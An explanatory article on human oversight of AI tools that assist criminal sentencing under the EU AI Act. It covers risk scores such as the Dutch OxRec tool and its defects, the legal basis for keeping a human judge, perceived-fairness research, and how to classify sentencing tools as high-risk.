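# Human oversight of AI used to assist criminal sentencing under the EU AI Act

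## How AI assists sentencing and what oversight means

Some courts use computer systems to help decide what happens to a person after a conviction. A system may estimate how likely the person is to offend again, propose a sentence, or summarise the file and draft the reasons for the judgment. The European Union's Artificial Intelligence Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, the "AI Act") classes such tools as high-risk and requires that people can oversee them. Human oversight here means that assigned people can understand an AI system in use, monitor it, and disregard, override or stop it.

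Courts are drawn to AI largely for practical reasons. Rechtspraak's *Verantwoord en innovatief* (2025), the Dutch judiciary's AI strategy, lists a structural shortage of judges, access to justice and long waiting times among the problems that AI may help to solve. This motive affects oversight, since checking a tool's output uses some of the time the court hoped to save.

### How a judge reaches a sentence

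Sentencing law differs between countries, but the order of reasoning is similar enough for one published version to serve as a guide. The Scottish Sentencing Council's *Sentencing process steps* begins with the seriousness of the offence, which depends on the offender's culpability and the harm the offence caused or might have caused. The judge then selects a matching range of sentences, within any statutory minimum and maximum, taking account of guidelines and earlier judgments. Next, the judge weighs aggravating and mitigating facts, including those personal to the offender, and sets a "headline" sentence. The judge then adjusts it for any guilty plea and time already spent in custody, and makes any additional orders. Finally, the judge checks that the overall sentence is fair and proportionate, and gives reasons.

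The Sentencing Academy, a British research body, gives the example of a street robbery in England. If the court finds both the harm and the offender's responsibility to be intermediate, the guideline sets a starting point of four years and a range of three to six. The court then considers aggravating and mitigating facts, which can raise or lower the sentence.

German law gives the judge a statutory range but no starting figure of this kind. The judge bases the penalty on the offender's guilt and weighs factors such as motives, the consequences of the offence, the offender's history and circumstances, and conduct afterwards, including efforts to make restitution. Both Scottish and German judges must avoid double counting. If an offence is violent by definition, for example, the judge may not increase the sentence simply because it involved violence.

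A forecast of future behaviour has a limited role in sentencing. It matters more for particular questions, such as whether to suspend a prison term, than for how blameworthy the robbery was, on which it has no bearing. German courts suspend a term of up to one year if they expect that the sentence will be enough of a warning and that the person will commit no further offences. In Scotland, protecting the public is also one of the recognised purposes of a sentence, alongside punishment, rehabilitation, making amends and expressing disapproval.

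The court's reasons explain how the steps in sentencing connect. A German judgment must set out the circumstances that were decisive for the penalty, and a Scottish judge must explain any departure from an applicable guideline. A defendant who wants to know how the court got from a range of three to six years to a five-year sentence has little besides these reasons to rely on.

### What the tools put before the judge

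A risk score is a statistical estimate of how likely a person is to reoffend. Someone enters recorded facts such as age and previous convictions, and a formula weights them to produce a probability, which the tool usually presents as a category such as "low" or "high" risk. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, a review of research on these instruments, point out that the cut-off between categories is a normative choice. Data alone cannot settle whether a 35% chance of reoffending should count as high. They also note that most instruments in use, including the American tool COMPAS, appear to rely on older statistical methods rather than modern machine learning.

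Such tools are moderately accurate. Researchers usually measure accuracy by the "area under the curve", which is the chance that the tool gives a higher score to a randomly chosen person who reoffends than to a randomly chosen person who does not. A coin toss would score 0.5 and a perfect tool 1. For instruments used in sentencing, one systematic review cited by Dyevre and Shahvaroughi found values between 0.57 and 0.75 in studies of more than 500 people. At the top of that range, the tool still ranks one such pair in four wrongly. Very few studies report calibration, which is whether, for example, about 10% of people with a 10% score reoffend. A judge who reads a percentage presumably assumes that they do.

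The same review represents the tool's prediction as f(X), where X is the recorded facts, and the judge's prediction as g(X, U, ε). U is relevant information that the judge perceives but the data leave out, such as remorse, and ε is noise, such as fatigue or a misleading impression of the defendant's manner. The best reason to let a judge depart from a score is U, though the judge has good reason to hesitate before doing so because of ε. Neither prediction determines the sentence, because the judge must also consider matters such as retribution and deterrence.

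In one well-documented deployment, the three Dutch probation organisations began using OxRec, a tool that estimates the risk of reoffending, in 2018. The score reaches the judge indirectly. A probation officer weighs it together with the offence and the person's record and personal circumstances, then advises the prosecutor and the court, for instance on whether treatment or a ban on entering certain places could reduce the risk. According to *Risicovol algoritmegebruik*, a February 2026 report by the Dutch justice inspectorate (Inspectie Justitie en Veiligheid), officers had to use risk algorithms when preparing their advice and explicitly took the results into account, so the results also reached the court.

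The inspectorate found three defects in the OxRec software, all present since 2018. It estimated from computer simulations that a correct version would have produced a different risk category in about 21% of cases, usually a higher one. The probation organisations paused the tool on 12 February 2026. State Secretary Van Bruggen told a member of parliament in *Vragen van het lid Struijs (50PLUS) aan de Staatssecretaris* (2026) that the 21% concerned reoffending in general and that the figure for violent reoffending was 6%. The organisations intend to bring OxRec back once they have made all the improvements.

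Other tools search a collection of past judgments for cases that resemble the present one and display a typical sentence or a range. For the street robbery, in an invented example, the judge might read that half of the sentences in 200 comparable cases were between three and a half and five years. Unlike a guideline range, which sets out how courts ought to sentence, this range records how they did sentence, including any unjustified differences. It also depends on which cases count as comparable. If the collection holds no information about restitution, the range will mix offenders who repaid their victims with offenders who did not. Because the suggestion is in years and months, the judge can adopt it as it stands, whereas a risk score leaves the judge to work out what, if anything, it implies for the sentence.

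A general model is a language model built for many tasks rather than specifically for sentencing. It gives the judge text, which may be a summary of the file, an analysis of how the law applies to the facts, or draft reasons. Each of these can affect the outcome even if it contains no recommendation. A judge who relies on a summary that omits a mitigating fact may never weigh that fact.

In spring 2025 the Rotterdam District Court experimented with using AI to structure and phrase the part of a criminal judgment that explains the sentence, according to Advocatie, a Dutch legal news site. Criminal judges and a court lawyer checked the AI's suggestions and changed them where necessary, and nobody entered privacy-sensitive information. The judges were enthusiastic about the efficiency and the clear structure. However, they found public AI tools of limited use, partly because of data protection,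 and were considering a closed internal system.

The Rotterdam judges stressed that the AI neither took nor prepared any decision. Drafting seems to stay separate from deciding if the judges settle both the sentence and their grounds for it before using the model, which then helps only with wording. If they have settled only the number of months, some of the grounds may come from the model, and the judgment can then describe a weighing of factors that nobody carried out.

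### The AI Act and its timetable

The AI Act regulates AI systems according to risk. The European Commission's *AI Act* page describes four levels: unacceptable risk, which the Act bans; high risk, which it allows under set requirements; limited risk; and minimal or no risk. Annex III of the Act lists high-risk uses, and whether a sentencing tool falls under it depends on the tool's intended purpose. The duties fall mainly on the provider, which develops an AI system or commissions its development and supplies it under its own name, and the deployer, which uses the system under its authority. The deployer of a sentencing tool is usually a court or court administration, though for OxRec it is the probation organisations that use the tool. The duties for the uses in Annex III, including human oversight, do not yet apply. They were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the European Parliament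 and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, postponed them to 2 December 2027.

The amending regulation dates from 8 July 2026 and took effect on 27 July, six days before the original deadline, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Its preamble attributes the delay mainly to late technical standards and to delays in setting up the national authorities that will supervise the rules. The law presumes that a provider who follows the standards meets the corresponding requirements. European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026, according to the updated version of the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) timeline, they had published one standard for high-risk systems, on quality management, and were still developing the rest, so courts that want to prepare early must work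 from the Act's text without the full set of standards.

The Act may apply later to tools already in use. It covers a high-risk system that enters service before 2 December 2027 only if the system's design changes significantly on or after that date. However, providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. The Inspectie Justitie en Veiligheid therefore expects the Act to govern OxRec from 2030. It regards OxRec as a high-risk AI system, though that classification needs to be argued for. Bijlsma, Bex and colleagues use the same tool in *Wat valt onder de AI-verordening?* to explore where traditional statistics ends and AI begins.

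The postponement does not leave courts and probation services free of rules in the meantime. Under the AI Act's *Article 113*, which sets the dates of application, most of the bans have applied since 2 February 2025. Data protection law applies as well. The inspectorate faulted the Dutch probation organisations for having no data protection impact assessments, the written analyses of privacy risks that EU law already requires for profiling tools of this sort. (Profiling is the automated processing of personal data to evaluate or predict something about a person.)

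### Deciding, reviewing and monitoring

Keeping "a human in the loop" in a court can mean that a person decides, reviews or monitors. A person who decides sets the sentence and is responsible for it, using the tool's output as one piece of information among others. A reviewer has the narrower job of checking each output against the file and accepting, correcting or rejecting it. A person who monitors examines the whole system across many cases, looking for errors and drift that would not be visible in any single case. Article 14 of the AI Act, which covers human oversight, does not use these labels, but the abilities it requires range from spotting malfunctions to overriding a particular output. One person may do more than one of these jobs. For example, a judge who reads a draft both reviews and decides, but will rarely be in a position to monitor.

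While OxRec was in use, judges passed every sentence and probation officers considered every score before writing their advice, yet its defects went unnoticed for years. An officer reviewing a single case had little chance of finding them, because a risk category that is one step too low looks like any other. Monitoring was missing. The Inspectie Justitie en Veiligheid found that the organisations gave no clear direction on use, periodic validation or maintenance, and simulations were needed to show the scale of the problem.

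The review of individual scores also had weaknesses. According to training material, the algorithms were only meant to support officers' judgement, but in some situations the organisations encouraged officers to adopt the result. Speakers on an internal podcast claimed that an officer's judgement without OxRec was no better than a coin toss. Officers also learned too little about how the tool worked to recognise when a result was less reliable. These conditions favour automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output.

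Monitoring cannot correct an individual sentence. Finding that a fifth of the risk categories were wrong does not show what sentence any one defendant should have received. When the member of parliament asked what OxRec's errors had led to, Van Bruggen replied that it was impossible to establish afterwards whether the errors had changed officers' advice, let alone courts' decisions. Van Bruggen said this was because the advice always rested on a human judgement, which nobody can reconstruct.

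## Why the law requires a human to decide the sentence

European law relies on human judgement as a safeguard, even though nobody can reconstruct how far a score influenced a particular official's decision. The legislature justifies this in *Recital 61* of the AI Act, which treats AI as high-risk if it helps courts to research and interpret facts and law, or to apply the law to a particular case. It does so because such AI could affect democracy, the rule of law, individual freedoms and the rights to an effective remedy and a fair trial. The recital mentions bias, error and opacity as particular risks. It allows AI to support judges' decision-making power or their independence, but "the final decision-making must remain a human-driven activity".

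Combined with the human rights law behind it, the recital yields roughly this argument about sentencing:

1. A sentence can take away a person's liberty.
2. Anyone facing a criminal charge has a right to a fair hearing before an independent and impartial tribunal, under Article 6 of the European Convention on Human Rights and Article 47 of the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights.
3. AI can bring bias, error and opacity into that hearing.
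4. Therefore AI may support the judge, but a human must make the final decision.

The premises are sound, but they do not yet establish that a human must decide the sentence. They show that a court needs strong safeguards when it uses AI, and a human decision-maker is only one possible safeguard.

### From a fair trial to a human judge

The right to liberty in Article 5 of the Convention overlaps with the right to a fair trial. According to the Council of Europe's *Relevant human rights and principles*, which covers AI in the justice system, imprisonment can breach both rights if the trial was too summary for a thorough and objective assessment of the person's case. The reasoning in a detention order also helps determine whether the detention is arbitrary. If a court imprisoned somebody based on a score and gave no reasoning of its own, its decision would therefore be hard to defend.

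Still, the threat to liberty explains why the standard for sentencing is high, but not whether a human must be the one to meet it. A defendant facing five years in prison has an interest in an accurate and proportionate sentence. If a machine produced such sentences more reliably than judges do, an argument from liberty alone would favour the machine. The high-risk classification does not depend on liberty either, since the European Commission's *Administration of justice and democratic processes* page also lists as high-risk a system that drafts decisions in small civil claims, where nobody faces prison.

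Górski (2023), in *Why a Human Court?*, sees no reason in principle why AI should fail the test of judicial independence if technical safeguards protect the algorithm from the other branches of government and from the parties. In Górski's view, independence means freedom from undue interference, and a judge can have it while relying heavily on information that other people produced. Legal training, case-law databases and personal prejudices shape human judges too. Some lawyers think that judicial independence does rule out AI. Górski cites one view that a court issuing judgments through AI cannot be independent, and another that government influence over data centres, training data or the design of the algorithm would put the court's independence in doubt.

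This reply seems right in principle but a little too hasty about practice. A minister who wanted harsher sentences would have to influence hundreds of judges, whereas someone who changes a tool's cut-off for "high risk" affects every case in which a court uses it. Judicial independence is therefore a good reason for courts to control how their tools are chosen, designed and updated. It is a weaker reason to require a human to make the final decision, because a judge who trusts a manipulated score lets the interference affect the sentence.

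The Council of Europe warns that judges may feel compelled to follow an AI system's recommendations because the system seems superior, especially if they lack permanent posts or could incur personal liability. Their decisions could then become standardised. Reserving the decision for a judge does little to prevent this if the judge expects to suffer for departing from the recommendation.

Górski considers the requirement of fairness a better basis for the mandate. The European Court of Human Rights holds that a court must properly examine the parties' submissions, arguments and evidence, a duty separate from the duty to give reasons. In *Cupiał v. Poland*, for example, it criticised national judges for making no effort to analyse an issue the applicant had raised. Górski argues that AI cannot examine a case in this way, because evidence varies in ways that nobody can specify in advance, and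 weighing it requires understanding how the pieces connect and what society currently accepts as just. He adds that courts must sometimes respond to failures of the other branches of government, which takes political judgement.

Górski's argument rests on what AI could not do in 2023, so it weakens as AI improves. The duty of examination is a more durable basis because it falls on the tribunal whatever tools the tribunal uses. The courts in *Cupiał* breached this duty without any AI, and a judge who signs a draft without considering the defendant's evidence of restitution breaches it too. The fair-trial argument therefore applies to an inattentive judge as much as to an unsupervised machine, and the mere presence of a judge does not satisfy the duty.

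Of the three problems of bias, error and opacity, the OxRec example above illustrates error. The Council of Europe explains that bias can arise when a tool uses variables such as criminal history and family background, because the outcome for one person may then depend on how a group behaved in the past. Judges may miss this bias because they assume mathematics is neutral. Opacity makes it harder to contest, particularly when trade secrets restrict access to the system.

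A judge's written reasons offer the defendant an explanation of the sentence that an appeal court can test. Human judges can also be biased, mistaken and opaque, and Górski suggests that AI could be more transparent than a judge, because an expert can inspect a dataset but nobody can inspect a judge's mind. However, the expert would need access to the dataset, and even then it would not explain to a defendant why their sentence is five years.

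So the argument also needs a premise about what a human contributes. In *Better together?*, Corrêa, Garsia and Elbi (2025) find three possible contributions in the literature: people may correct a system's errors and biases, can answer for a decision, which a machine cannot do, and can respond with empathy to circumstances that a fixed standard ignores.

Whether judges correct the tool's errors is a factual question, and this reason for requiring a human fails if they do not notice the errors. Empathy can help a judge see why it matters that a robber repaid the victim, but a misleading impression of the defendant can also produce it. Accountability seems the strongest reason, because it does not require the judge to be more accurate than the tool. The law gives the power to punish to appointed judges, who must justify its use and whose judgments a higher court can overturn. Nobody can hold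 a machine to account in this way. But the judge must do more than sign the sentence, because a judge who can explain it only by pointing to the tool is not really accountable for it.

Corrêa and colleagues conclude that the AI Act only partly achieves these aims. The weaknesses they identify include how the Act divides oversight duties between providers and deployers, and its lack of provisions on oversight at the organisational level and on how long oversight should last.

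### Which rules bind the court

Recital 61, like other recitals, sets out the legislature's reasoning. *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI*, an independent guide to the 2026 amendments, explains that recitals have no binding force by themselves but influence how courts and authorities interpret the articles. A defendant could cite recital 61 to support a particular reading of an article, but the recital alone would not be enough to overturn a sentence.

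Article 14 of the AI Act is binding but narrower. Providers must design high-risk systems so that people can effectively oversee them during use. They may build oversight measures into the system, identify measures for the deployer to carry out, or both. They must supply the system in a form that lets the people assigned to oversight, as appropriate and proportionate, understand, monitor, override and stop it, and remain aware of automation bias.

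Article 14's requirements concern the tool and the conditions in which people use it. The article does not state that a human must pass sentence, and it gives a defendant no right to a human judge. It also has no rule for sentencing comparable to its rule for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. For that use, the deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it, subject to exceptions in areas such as law enforcement.

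Article 14, read alone, might allow a system to pass sentence by itself while an official watched, ready to stop it. Recital 61 counts strongly against that reading, and national law may well forbid the arrangement anyway. Germany's constitution, for instance, entrusts judicial power to judges. The Charter and the Convention are also binding and give defendants rights, but neither specifies that the tribunal must be human, presumably because the drafters had no reason to consider anything else.

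Data protection law comes closer to regulating the decision itself. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2016/680* (2016), known as the Law Enforcement Directive, covers the use of personal data, including by criminal courts, to prosecute crimes and carry out penalties. Under its Article 11, *Automated individual decision-making*, member states must prohibit decisions based solely on automated processing, including profiling, if they have an adverse legal effect on a person or significantly affect that person. A prison sentence does both. EU or national law may authorise exceptions, but only with appropriate safeguards, including at least the right to obtain human intervention. Decisions based on sensitive data, such as health or ethnic origin, must meet further conditions.

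Article 11 already operates through national legislation, unlike the AI Act's oversight duties. It offers less protection than recital 61 in one respect, because a legislature could authorise a fully automated decision and provide human intervention only on request. The word "solely" also creates a difficulty, since a decision does not look solely automated if a judge reads a score and then passes sentence.

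The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) considered a similar division of labour in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually known as the SCHUFA case after the German credit agency involved. SCHUFA calculated the probability that a person would meet payment commitments, and a bank used it when deciding whether to lend. The court held that producing the probability was itself automated decision-making under Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) where the recipient "draws strongly" on it to establish, carry out or end a contract. A narrower reading would have left the person without Article 22 protection, because SCHUFA would not have made a decision and the bank's decision would not have been fully automated.

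The CJEU reasoned that treating the credit score only as preparation would create a risk of circumvention and a gap in legal protection, as quoted in Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors*. An insufficient score led the bank to refuse the loan "in almost all cases". That description came from the German court that had referred the case (Verfassungsblog, 2023), so the CJEU did not itself investigate how much weight banks give to scores.

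The ruling does not automatically apply to sentencing, because it interprets the GDPR, which leaves the prosecution of crimes to the Law Enforcement Directive. However, the relevant provisions of the two laws have similar wording, and the danger of circumvention is much the same. If a court refused to suspend the sentence of nearly everyone whom a tool rated "high" and suspended it for nearly everyone else, a defendant could argue that the score was the decision and that the judge's part in it was a formality.

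The argument would be much weaker if judges regularly departed from the rating for reasons specific to the person. It would probably also be weaker for OxRec, because the score reached the judge only through a probation officer's advice. The most useful evidence would be the pattern over many cases, because a single sentence that agrees with the score could result from either independent judgement or deference.

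### Is perceived fairness a reason?

Another justification for the mandate is that people perceive human judging as fairer than purely algorithmic judging. *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap* (Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments in which 7,651 participants evaluated decisions about sentencing, bail and arbitration made by a human, by an algorithm, or by a human who had reviewed an algorithm's recommendation and kept the final say. The hybrid procedure eliminated the gap in perceived fairness, even when the human's scrutiny was minimal. It closed the gap fully among White and conservative participants but only partly among Black liberals.

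A seminar summary of an earlier version, published by the Amsterdam Center for Law and Economics as ACLE (2025), describes the design in more detail. The researchers randomly assigned participants to a court with no human oversight, a court with no algorithm or a hybrid court. When a human judge was involved, they also varied whether the judge's review was thorough or brief. Low human involvement was enough to close the gap.

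The gap in perceived fairness between human and AI judges can be small. Innovation Origins, a technology news site, reports average procedural fairness scores of 4.4 out of 7 for human judges and slightly below 4 for AI judges. An AI-led procedure with a hearing and an interpretable decision scored as well as a human-led procedure with neither. This suggests that people value a human judge partly for the chance to speak and to understand the outcome.

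Courts depend on people accepting unfavorable judgments, so they have good reason to care about such perceptions. But perceived fairness cannot justify the AI Act's requirement, in Article 14, that people be able to oversee the system effectively. If a glance satisfies the public as well as a careful review does, a court does not need the careful review to maintain public confidence. The participants were also evaluating decisions about others, and a defendant whose own liberty is at stake might care more about how closely the judge had looked.

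Perceived fairness is better understood as a by-product of human oversight, welcome when the oversight is real. If the oversight is only nominal, it can do harm, because people who believe that a judge has checked the output have less reason to question the tool. Chen and colleagues use the term "human-washing" for the risk that nominal oversight may lend legitimacy to a substantively flawed algorithmic process.

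### Two objections to the mandate

Human judges are not very consistent. One judge may give a street robber four years where a colleague would give five, and the same judge may be harsher on a bad day. A conventional statistical tool always gives the same output for the same facts. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi write the tool's prediction as f(X) and the judge's as g(X, U, ε), where ε is the noise. Leaving the final decision to a human therefore seems to bring back the noise that the tool removed, which is a problem if like cases deserve like sentences.

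This is a real disadvantage wherever judges' departures from a tool are mostly noise. However, a tool is consistent only about the facts it receives. If nobody has recorded that one of two robbers repaid the victim, it will treat them alike, and identical sentences could be unjust. Consistency also spreads mistakes, because the defects in OxRec could affect anyone the probation organisations assessed with it, whereas an unusually harsh judge affects the people who appear in that judge's court.

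A court can pursue consistency and still leave the decision to the judge. Guidelines and appeals already promote consistency, and a judge could compare a provisional sentence with the range in similar cases before setting the final one. The consistency objection is weaker still for general models if they answer the same question differently on different occasions. This does not prove that judges sentence better than a well-tested tool would, but the case for requiring a human to decide does not depend on that claim if it rests on accountability.

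In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Ben Green (2021) surveyed 41 policies that prescribe human oversight and found two connected flaws. The evidence suggests that people cannot perform the oversight the policies expect of them. By assuming that they can, the policies legitimise faulty and controversial tools without fixing what is wrong with them. This gives governments a false sense of security and lets agencies and vendors avoid responsibility for the harm the tools cause.

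Green proposes institutional oversight instead. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one at all and produce evidence that any human oversight it plans will work. The public would then have to review and approve this justification through a democratic process.

The fairness experiments support Green's point about legitimacy, since minimal review was enough to reassure most participants. OxRec is also consistent with it, since the human judgement meant as a safeguard also made the tool's influence impossible to trace.

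The AI Act combines human oversight with other requirements for high-risk systems. Article 14 directs oversight in particular at risks that persist despite those other requirements, so a provider cannot excuse a defective tool by pointing to the judge who uses it. The article also expressly mentions automation bias, but it requires only that people be enabled to remain aware of the bias, and a judge who is aware of it can still succumb to it.

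*Humans in automated decision-making under the GDPR and AI Act* goes further to address Green's concern. It argues that human oversight needs continuous and rigorous assessment of whether the human control is effective, because otherwise oversight may fail to protect people and could even leave them worse off. On this view, Green may be right about any given tool, and the deployer is responsible for checking.

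Sentencing also differs from uses of AI in which an agency could not cope without the algorithm, because a court can withdraw a tool that judges prove unable to oversee, and the judges can sentence as they did before. Green's argument is therefore a reason against introducing a tool merely because oversight is promised. It does not support letting the tool decide, which would remove even the imperfect check. A court can accept both the mandate and most of the critique if it keeps the decision with the judge and, before adopting a tool, requires evidence that judges who use it still make the decision themselves.

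### Similar limits outside the EU

Courts elsewhere have reserved sentencing decisions for judges under their own rules, but the limits they set differ. *Same words, different worlds* (2026), a comparative paper on AI in the courts, attributes differences between legal systems partly to factors outside the law, such as different views on which judicial functions to make more efficient.

Two American rulings that Green discusses limit the weight judges may give a risk score. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Supreme Court of Wisconsin allowed judges to consider a COMPAS score but not to use it to determine whether to imprison someone or how severe the sentence should be. The judge must identify other factors that independently support the sentence, and a report containing the score must include written warnings about its limitations. In *Malenchik v. State* (2010), the Supreme Court of Indiana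 held that scores are not aggravating or mitigating circumstances and may not determine the length of a sentence, but that judges may consider them when deciding how the offender serves it, for instance on probation. Limits on weight are difficult to enforce, since a judge who gives several independent reasons for a five-year term may still have arrived at five years because of the score.

England and Wales rely more on personal responsibility. Under the judiciary's guidance on AI, first issued in December 2023, judges are personally responsible for material produced in their name. This applies to a language model's draft as much as to a clerk's, so the judge has a reason to check it. The guidance does not specify how much influence the draft may have.

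Brazil has stricter rules on prediction. Resolution 615 of 2025, from the National Council of Justice, which oversees the administration of the country's courts, prohibits AI systems that assess people's traits or behaviour to predict crime or reoffending as grounds for judicial decisions. It permits generative AI as an aid, but the judge remains fully responsible for the decision. A Brazilian judge may therefore use a language model to help draft a judgment, but could not use an AI system's forecast of reoffending to justify refusing a suspended sentence. Recital 61 contains no such ban, so the judge would decide how much weight to give the forecast.

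## Finding out whether a sentencing tool is covered

The AI Act's rules on human oversight apply only to high-risk systems, so a court that uses AI in sentencing first needs to know whether its tool is high-risk. Under Article 6, certain products and their safety components, such as parts of medical devices, are high-risk, and so is a system whose intended purpose matches a use listed in Annex III. The listed uses that matter for sentencing are assisting judicial authorities (point 8(a)) and assessing the risk of reoffending (point 6(d)).

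The fullest guide to the test is the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*, published on 19 May 2026. The guidelines are not binding, and only the CJEU can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the law firm Addleshaw Goddard notes that national enforcement authorities will probably follow them. According to Secure Privacy, a compliance vendor, the consultation on the draft ran until 23 July and the Commission promised a final version by the end of 2026. The final version does not seem to have appeared by early December, so the Commission's examples could still change.

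To be covered, a tool must also be an AI system, which the Act defines as a machine-based system that infers from its input how to generate outputs such as predictions, content or recommendations. A language model clearly meets this definition. It is less certain that older risk instruments do, because their software only applies weights that statisticians fitted to past cases years ago. If such an instrument is not an AI system, the Act does not apply to it, however much it influences the sentence. A court can avoid the dispute by treating the instrument as an AI system anyway.

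### Step 1: the intended purpose

A tool's classification depends on what its provider intends it for, as shown by the provider's instructions, sales and promotional texts, and technical documents. The provider must classify the tool before supplying it, under the supervision of national authorities, so a tool can be high-risk before any judge has used it. A manual that describes a function for proposing sentences counts for more than a product name such as "case-management software".

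A provider cannot avoid coverage by dividing a tool into parts that look harmless on their own. The European Commission gives the example of a system for repetitive cases that extracts the facts of a claim, finds similar past decisions and suggests text for the new one. The part that extracts facts might be exempt on its own, but together the parts can materially influence the decision, so the Commission classifies them as one system. The same applies to "agentic" systems, in which several AI components coordinate their actions.

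### Step 2: help with facts and law

Point 8(a) covers systems intended to help a judicial authority, or somebody acting on its behalf, to research and interpret facts and law and to apply the law to the facts of a particular case. A criminal court is a judicial authority. A court-appointed expert may count as acting on the court's behalf if the expert works on its instructions and under its control. A defence lawyer does not act on the court's behalf, so software that helps the lawyer argue for a shorter sentence falls outside point 8(a).

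Prosecutors are harder to classify. The Commission generally treats them as law enforcement authorities and accepts them as judicial authorities only if they are sufficiently independent. Unless it also assesses the offender's risk, character or record, a tool that proposes what sentence a prosecutor should request might therefore fall outside the points on both law enforcement and the administration of justice, even though the judge would still hear the figure in court.

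Point 8(a) joins the two tasks with "and", so read literally it covers only tools that help with both. The Commission treats the tasks as alternatives, because help with either can be highly significant for an individual decision. This fits the purpose of the rule, since a misleading account of the facts can distort a sentence as much as a mistake in applying the law. But a provider facing a penalty could reasonably rely on the literal text, and the CJEU might agree. The dispute could decide whether a tool that only summarises the file is covered, but it matters little for one that drafts reasons, which helps with both tasks.

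Finding material is different from interpreting it. A judge who types "attempted robbery" into a database and receives a list of judgments is using a search engine. But a system that reads the facts of the robbery, selects the relevant precedents and suggests how they apply assists with the judicial task itself. A tool that reads the facts and proposes a range of sentences drawn from similar cases would also assist with that task.

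This distinction is less convincing for evidence. The Commission says that a system that searches the case file and reconstructs a chronology of events falls outside point 8(a), because it organises material without evaluating it. Yet deciding which events belong in a chronology can require judgement. If the system leaves out the day the robber repaid the victim, the judge may miss a mitigating fact as easily as with a poor summary.

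### Step 3: the risk of reoffending

Point 6(d) covers systems intended for law enforcement authorities, or others acting on their behalf, to assess the risk that a person will offend or reoffend. The Commission counts probation services among these authorities, so point 6(d) covers OxRec if it is an AI system.

The Commission counts criminal courts as law enforcement authorities under the AI Act, although they are not in the ordinary sense. It reasons that the Act defines "law enforcement authority" in the same way as the Law Enforcement Directive defines "competent authority", and that the two laws should be interpreted consistently. The AI Act Service Desk's *Law Enforcement* page, part of the Commission's online guidance, therefore lists as high-risk a system that estimates the likelihood of reoffending for criminal courts.

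Risk scores are probably covered even if judges are not treated as law enforcers. One might object to treating them that way because the Act deals with courts separately, in point 8, and because the label is hard to reconcile with judicial independence. But a judge who decides whether to suspend a prison term must predict the person's future conduct, so a score arguably helps to apply the law to the facts and also falls under point 8(a). The Commission's footnote on transcription supports this reading because it contrasts clerical tools with those that assess evidence, determine risk or draft reasons.

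### Step 4: the exemptions

Article 6(3) lets a provider exempt a system that Annex III would otherwise make high-risk, if the system is only meant to do one of four things:

- perform a narrow procedural task, such as sorting documents into fixed categories;
- improve the result of a human activity that is already complete, such as the style of a judgment that a judge has written;
- detect patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, without replacing or influencing a completed human assessment unless a person properly reviews it;
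- prepare for an assessment, for example by indexing the file.

The Commission interprets these conditions narrowly because they are exceptions to rules that protect fundamental rights. An exempt system must not materially influence the outcome. Sorting papers into folders is procedural, but labelling them "useful" or "less useful" is not, because it involves a value judgement. A list of relevant legal provisions can be preparatory, but a recommendation in the particular case cannot.

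Under these limits, a tool that compares a judge's provisional sentence with sentences in similar cases would probably not be exempt. The exemption for detecting patterns requires a completed assessment, and a provisional sentence can still change. The Commission gives an example of an exempt system that analyses finished eligibility checks for quality control and proposes nothing in live cases. A tool that reviewed a court's past sentences in this way might qualify, but probably not if it also evaluated individual judges. In a comparable example about recruitment, the Commission considers that assessing recruiters' decisions and personal characteristics amounts to profiling them.

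Profiling rules out all four exemptions. A risk score is profiling because the tool processes personal data automatically to predict how someone will behave. The provider therefore cannot claim the exemption for preparatory tasks, even if a probation officer and then a judge consider the score alongside other information. The AI Act Service Desk treats a system as exempt if it only collects and pre-sorts previous convictions and probation reports for an officer. Such a system may use the same records as a risk-scoring tool, but it does not produce a conclusion about the person.

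The provider decides whether an exemption applies. If one applies, neither the provider nor the court has to meet the high-risk duties. The provider must still document its assessment before supplying the system and register the system in a public EU database. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which postponed the Act's deadlines, simplified this registration but kept it mandatory. A court can look up the entry before buying the system, as the Commission encourages deployers to do. If the provider misclassified the system to avoid the rules, the authorities can order corrections and impose penalties.

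Adding a human reviewer does not take a tool out of the high-risk class, because a system meant to propose sentences has that purpose even if a judge must approve each proposal. A judge signs every judgment, so if a signature were enough for an exemption, almost no sentencing tool would have to meet the requirements meant to make human review effective. Human involvement can only help to show that the tool's own task is limited, for instance because the judge finished the text before the tool corrected its style.

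### Step 5: the ban on predicting crime from profiling alone

A use listed in Annex III may still be unlawful. Article 5(1)(d) bans AI systems that assess or predict a person's risk of committing an offence based solely on profiling or on personality traits and characteristics. The ban is relevant to sentencing because it can apply to assessments of reoffending as well as to predictive policing, according to an account of the Commission's guidelines on prohibited practices by the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank. A court considering a risk tool may want to check this first, since a banned tool needs no further classification.

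In the Commission's view, most risk scores fall outside the ban because of the word "solely". The ban does not apply to AI that supports a human assessment of a person's involvement in a crime if that assessment is already based on objective, verifiable facts directly linked to criminal activity. The Commission considers a conviction to be such a fact, so it classifies tools that predict reoffending by convicted people as high-risk rather than prohibited.

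This reasoning is weak if the tool's formula uses only age and family background, because a defendant could argue that the score still rests solely on profiling. By the time of sentencing, the court has already established the person's involvement in the crime, and the tool predicts whether the person will commit another. The conviction is why the court is assessing the person, but the formula doesn't use it to calculate the score.

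The Commission can fairly reply that point 6(d) expressly mentions reoffending, so the legislature must have expected some of these tools to be lawful, and people who might reoffend have, by definition, offended before. But that does not justify every formula. A tool that also takes into account the present offence and the person's conduct since then would be easier to defend.

The draft is less clear about a tool that relies only on a person's criminal record. One passage excludes such tools from point 6(d), but the ban mentions only profiling and personality traits. They are unlikely to fall outside both provisions, because using a record to predict someone's behaviour is profiling. The question is then again whether the prediction rests on profiling alone.

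### Six tools compared

The table shows how the Commission's guidance applies to six tools that a criminal court might use.

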